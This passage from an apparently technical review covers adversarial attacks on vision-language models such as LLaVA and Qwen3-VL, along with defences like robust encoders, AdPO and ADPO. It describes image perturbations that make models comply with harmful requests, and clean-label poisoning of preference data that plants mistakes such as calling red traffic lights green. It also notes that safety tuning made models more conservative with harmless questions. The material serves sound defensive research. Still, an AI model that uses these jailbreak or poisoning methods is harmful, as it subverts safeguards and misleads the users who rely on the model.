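Experiments show a similar gap in real networks, which are not linear. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with its usual image encoder, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Random noise left the model's captions and answers largely intact. Optimised changes of at most 8/255 cut its average CIDEr caption score from 100.3 to 1.1 and its accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.6% to zero. CIDEr measures overlap with captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.

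### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each colour value affects the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope it works on the target too.

Whether an attack on one model also works on another depends largely on the image encoder. Malik and colleagues altered everyday photographs from the COCO dataset to attack a LLaVA model that uses CLIP, again with a budget of 8/255. The altered photographs cut that model's caption score from 126.5 to 2.0. A second LLaVA had the same language model but used FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. It scored 114.1 on the same altered photographs, compared with 117.9 on clean ones. Photographs altered to attack the FARE model transferred better, lowering the CLIP model's score to 44.9.

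A defence can look strong just because the testers prepared their attack on a different model. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the defended model.

A model's score under attack also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for damaging changes. With a budget of 8/255, the FARE model's COCO score was 48.6 under a standard attack and 17.9 under a stronger one, which Malik and colleagues call an ensemble attack. The ensemble attack uses several reference captions or answers for each picture, then makes a second, more precise attempt on the pictures that withstood the first. Any search can miss the most damaging change, so a score under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case score.

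### Using preferences to make the encoder robust

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui et al., 2025) uses preference optimisation to change only the encoder, because the encoder is the weak point. It attaches CLIP's encoder to a language model with 450 million parameters, small enough to limit the compute needed for training, and trains on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. For each photograph $m$, it searches for an altered copy $m_{\mathrm{adv}}$ whose features lie as far as possible from the original encoder's features for $m$. The model's description of $m$ becomes the chosen response $y_w$, and its description of $m_{\mathrm{adv}}$ becomes the rejected response $y_l$.

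The loss has two parts. With $R$ again standing for the implicit reward, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid m,q)-R(y_l\mid m_{\mathrm{adv}},q)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_{\mathrm{adv}},q)$$

and AdPO minimises $\mathcal{L}_P+\lambda\mathcal{L}_A$, with $\lambda=1$ by default.

The preference part, $\mathcal{L}_P$, makes the good description more likely for the clean picture and the mistaken one less likely for the altered picture. It doesn't specify what the model should say about the altered picture, so $\mathcal{L}_A$ uses ordinary supervised training for invariance to teach the model to give the good description there too. Liu and colleagues write that the preference part alone preserves performance on clean pictures but does not significantly improve robustness, so much of the protection seems to come from the supervised part.

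The preference part also departs from the derivation of DPO. The loss omits the term $\beta\ln Z(x)$, which doesn't cancel here because the two responses belong to different pictures.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of $\lambda$. According to the description of the method, a larger value improves robustness but reduces clean performance, while the discussion of the experiments claims the opposite. The formula supports the first account, because $\lambda$ multiplies the only term that rewards a correct description of an altered picture.

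Liu and colleagues put their trained encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the rest of the model. The table compares it with CLIP and two earlier robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains the encoder to match altered pictures with their category names, and FARE trains it to keep the features of an altered picture close to CLIP's features for the clean one. All three robust encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255. The COCO columns give caption scores, and the VQAv2 columns give percent accuracy on questions about pictures.

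| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| AdPO | 109.2 | 65.3 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 41.1 | 32.4 |

AdPO improved captions for both clean and attacked pictures. Its lead over FARE on attacked VQAv2 questions was at most 1.9 points, which chance could explain in a test of 500 pictures. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, FARE scored slightly higher at 4/255 (10.9% vs. 10.1%).

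The benefit also depends on the language model. Liu and colleagues conclude that training with larger changes gives stronger protection, and the LLaVA results mostly support this. But with OpenFlamingo-9B, the encoder trained at 2/255 was more robust than the one trained at 4/255 in all eight attacked conditions.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model produce specific text, such as a false medical statement. With a budget of 4/255, such attacks succeeded in all 100 attempts against LLaVA with CLIP and in none against AdPO, even when AdPO was trained with half that budget. They succeeded three times against FARE trained with the smaller budget, so 100 attempts are too few to tell whether AdPO is more robust than FARE.

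### Starting from a stronger encoder

Malik and colleagues found that AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, but the two remained similarly limited under the ensemble attack. They attribute this shared limitation to the need to keep the new encoder compatible with a language model trained on CLIP's features.

They removed this constraint by choosing a robust encoder first and then training LLaVA around it. Their main encoder, which is the same size as CLIP's, comes from earlier work that used adversarial training on a web-scale collection of pictures and captions.

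Training a multimodal model for every candidate encoder would be expensive, so they used a quick screening test. For each candidate $\phi_r$, they fitted a linear map $W$ from its features to those of CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$ by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

They then classified attacked images by comparing the mapped features with CLIP's features for category names. Encoders did well if their adversarial training had included captions and poorly if it had used only ImageNet labels. This ranking matched the later results in LLaVA.

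The table averages two caption benchmarks and four question benchmarks. "Attacked" means the ensemble attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
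| Small encoder, robust training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Large-scale robust encoder, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, the large-scale robust encoder scored 28 points higher than FARE on captioning and 11.7 percentage points higher on question answering. The attack still removed more than half of its caption score and half of its accuracy on questions. The encoder also resisted targeted attacks at 8/255, which largely succeeded against FARE.

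Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with captions is what matters and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of captions and scale, because the encoder trained without captions was also smaller and had seen far less data. That encoder does show that training LLaVA around a robust encoder doesn't guarantee a good result.

Robust encoders, which are trained to ignore small changes to an image, can also lose fine detail in it. On clean TextVQA pictures, where small letters matter, accuracy was 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with the large-scale robust encoder. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are absent, the F1 scores were 86.4, 77.1 and 83.4, in the same order. The large-scale encoder lost much less than FARE, even though it withstood stronger attacks.

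### When adversarial training fails

The second row of the table shows a model that adversarial training made worse. During the last stage of LLaVA's training, Malik and colleagues searched for a damaging change to each picture, limited to 4/255, and trained the model to answer correctly anyway. With the CLIP encoder, this nearly halved the captioning score on clean pictures and gave no protection against the ensemble attack. With the robust encoder, the same procedure raised scores on attacked pictures by 1.9 points for captioning and 4.3 for question answering, but lowered them on clean pictures by 4.0 and 2.4 points.

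A likely reason is that these runs trained only the language model and the small network connecting it to the encoder, while the encoder stayed fixed. If a faint change to the pixels can scramble CLIP's features, the language model receives little usable information about the image and may learn to rely on it less. Malik and colleagues say that a robust encoder is a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of the whole model. Their results support this only for a fixed encoder, because they didn't report a run that also trained CLIP's encoder.

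Letting the robust encoder change during this stage reduced its protection. Under attack, the caption score fell from 43.5 to 35.1 and question-answering accuracy fell from 30.2% to 28.3%. The short adversarial training of LLaVA seems to have overwritten some of what the encoder had learned from far more data.

### Random noise as a defence

Random noise is a weak attack, but it can help as a defence. Malik and colleagues added noise to each picture just before the ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA processed it. This raised the model's scores under the ensemble attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and hardly changed its scores on clean pictures.

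The optimised change depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which the noise disrupts. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71 (1 means identical directions). In the model with the robust encoder and adversarial training, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could raise it only slightly.

How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. In the basic setting, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the noise. Malik and colleagues call this "black-box", although the term usually means that the attacker has no access to the weights. They also tried an attacker who expects noise and looks for a change that works on average over many noisy copies:

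$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. The defence still helped considerably. They caution that this protection does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, so noise is best regarded as an obstacle to attackers with limited knowledge.

Warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be adversarial helped only slightly with CLIP under the ensemble attack. Earlier researchers reported larger benefits from such prompts, but they used the weaker single attack.

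### Refusing harmful requests under attack

An attacker can also use a picture to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents a preference-tuning method called ADPO, unrelated to AdPO, to defend against this. The chosen response $y_w$ is a refusal or another safe answer, and the rejected response $y_l$ is harmful.

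The method has two stages. For each harmful request, the program finds a change $\delta^*$ to the picture that makes the harmful response as likely as possible. In the first stage, supervised training teaches a model to give the safe response despite that change, while ordinary questions help preserve its general ability. This model becomes the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}$ for the second stage, which uses the loss

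$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m+\delta^*,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m+\delta^*,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right)$$

ADPO gives the attacked image to the model in training and the clean image to the reference model. The quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches zero when the model prefers the safe response under attack as strongly as the reference model does without an attack. Unlike MoD-DPO, ADPO computes gradients through the corrupted input, so it directly trains the model's behaviour under attack.

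Weng and colleagues trained on only 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two attacks are white-box, with 200 requests each. The third combines manipulative wording with unaltered images. The last column gives the score on LLaVABench, a test of ordinary helpfulness.

| Training | One change for all requests | Separate image for each request | Manipulative wording | LLaVABench |
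|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 84.0 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| Supervised safety training | 19.0 | 76.0 | 27.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 9.6 | 54.4 |
| DPO with attacked pictures in the loss | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 51.6 |
| DPO with the robust reference model | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 47.7 |
| ADPO (both) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 48.2 |

After plain DPO, a third of the attacks with separate images still succeeded, while ADPO stopped all but one of 200. Using the robust reference model alone did almost as well. That model had already been trained with supervision on attacked images, and the published comparison doesn't show how it performed before DPO. The preference stage may therefore have contributed little, which would fit the role of the supervised term in AdPO.

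The protection made the model less useful, lowering its LLaVABench score by 11.3 points, compared with 5.1 for plain DPO. After ADPO, LLaVA-1.6-7B resisted both white-box attacks completely, but its LLaVABench score fell from 66.8 to 50.9, and its correct answers to 1,000 questions about text in pictures fell from 500 to 433. Weng and colleagues suggest that training made the models more conservative with harmless questions. They also note that they generated the training attacks with a single algorithm.

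These results don't show that the tuned model reads attacked pictures correctly, because a model that refused every request would also stop every attack in the table. The tests of AdPO and the robust encoders, by contrast, require a correct caption or answer. Safety training can also miss unfamiliar ways of presenting a request. Rashid and Dasu report in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) that models trained on whole images often fail to refuse harmful content spread across several images, and they propose an adapted DPO loss to fix this.

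### Tampering with the preference data

An attacker can also interfere before the tuning starts. Jian and Yang (2026) did this in *DPOison-VL* using only correct labels. In one of their examples, the attacker contributes photographs of green traffic lights with the question "What color is the traffic light?" The chosen response says green and the rejected one says red, so a person checking the pair would find nothing wrong. But the attacker has altered each photograph, by at most 8/255 per colour value, so that learning from the pair pushes the model towards calling red lights green. After training, the model makes this mistake on unaltered photographs.

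The attacker needs the ability to add pairs to the training set and access to the model's starting weights, which are public for open models. The attacker cannot change the rest of the data, interfere with training or alter the pictures that users later upload.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B, with 200 new photographs for each test. "Added pairs" is the number of added pairs as a percentage of the 12,283 clean pairs. The last two columns give the success rate when the added pictures carried random noise of the same maximum size and when the attacker openly swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

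| Intended mistake | Added pairs | Success | Success with random noise | Success with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump identified as Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 98.5% |

Reaching the 98% success rate took about 246 added pairs. The altered pictures did about as much harm as swapped labels, so checking that every label is correct gives little protection. The random-noise column again shows the gap between random and optimised changes.

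Ordinary tests would probably miss the tampering, because the model still recognised green lights correctly 97.2% of the time and its scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. Jian and Yang also tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models were not reliably safer. With 5% added pairs, the attack on red cars succeeded 86.0% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 66.5% for the smaller one.

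The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker didn't have the target model's weights. Jian and Yang prepared the pictures on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train the other three models, with success rates from 12.5% to 59.0%. When they used the same pairs with unaltered pictures, the rate was at most 0.5%.

They tried two kinds of defence on Qwen3-VL-2B:

- **Processing the pictures before training.** Random cropping and resizing raised the number of added pairs the attacker needed, but the attack on identity still reached about 90% with 3% added pairs. JPEG compression largely stopped the attack on car colour, while the other two still succeeded with enough pairs.
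- **Filtering out unusual pictures.** When the best of three filters removed the most suspicious 10% of pictures, it caught 12.9% of the altered ones. Random removal would catch 10%.

None of these defences uses a robust encoder. A robust encoder might make the attack harder if the attack relies on faint changes that strongly affect the encoder, but the experiments don't test this. The experiments also cover only standard DPO on still images. MoD-DPO builds its preference pairs from public videos, which could give an attacker a similar opportunity, but its loss and its use of sound may change how well the attack works.

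### Attacks through the irrelevant input

These studies don't show how well a model trained for cross-modal invariance withstands a deliberate attack on the input it should ignore, because none of them tests such an attack. Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues altered the picture that the model had to describe or answer questions about. Chaubey and colleagues corrupted the irrelevant input of their MoD-DPO model but didn't optimise the corruption. Cai and colleagues trained on worst-case changes to the vectors of irrelevant inputs, but measured robustness with ordinary text and images.

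The closest evidence comes from the ADPO experiments. In the attack that uses a separate optimised image for each harmful request, the text states the request in full, so the model doesn't need the image to understand it. These images made the untuned LLaVA-1.5 comply in 84% of cases, and ADPO reduced this to 0.5%. Training can therefore keep a model refusing when it is attacked through an image it doesn't need, but these results don't establish that a model would keep answering "Is a dog visible?" correctly while an attacker altered the soundtrack.

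Malik and colleagues gave one version of LLaVA two image encoders, CLIP and a robust one. Under a standard attack with a budget of 8/255, this version scored 10.9 on COCO, compared with 75.6 for the robust encoder alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone. An attacker could apparently exploit the weaker encoder even though the model also had input from the stronger one. An omni model with a robust image encoder and a fragile sound encoder may have the same problem, unless the language model has learned to disregard the sound.

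That might be easier to achieve than robustness to an attacked picture, because the language model doesn't need the sound to answer a question about the picture. When adversarial training failed with CLIP, the model still needed the scrambled features to answer.

Training on changes to a model's internal vectors may not be enough, however. Weng and colleagues put worst-case changes to the language model's internal vectors into the DPO loss in place of altered pictures. The attack with separate images then succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% after training on altered pictures and 33.0% after plain DPO. The difference almost disappeared when they also used a robust reference model, so the result depends on the rest of the training. Cai and colleagues perturb vectors at a different point in the network, but their models could have a similar weakness against altered pixels or sound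 waves.

A direct test would replace the average in the flip rate with a search for the worst case on each question:

$$\text{worst-case flip rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{u_i'\in\,\mathcal{U}_i}\ \mathbb{1}\big[a(r_i,u_i',q_i)\ne a(r_i,u_i,q_i)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, and $\mathcal{U}_i$ is the set of soundtracks the attacker may use. The picture $r_i$ and the question $q_i$ stay the same. Unlike in the digit experiments, a large change to the soundtrack cannot alter the correct answer, as long as the picture determines that answer. Testers could start with faint changes to the original soundtrack and eventually allow any soundtrack.

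A fair comparison would require optimising the attack separately against the untrained model, a version tuned with plain DPO and one tuned with MoD-DPO. Soundtracks optimised only against the untrained model might fail on the others because the attack didn't carry over.
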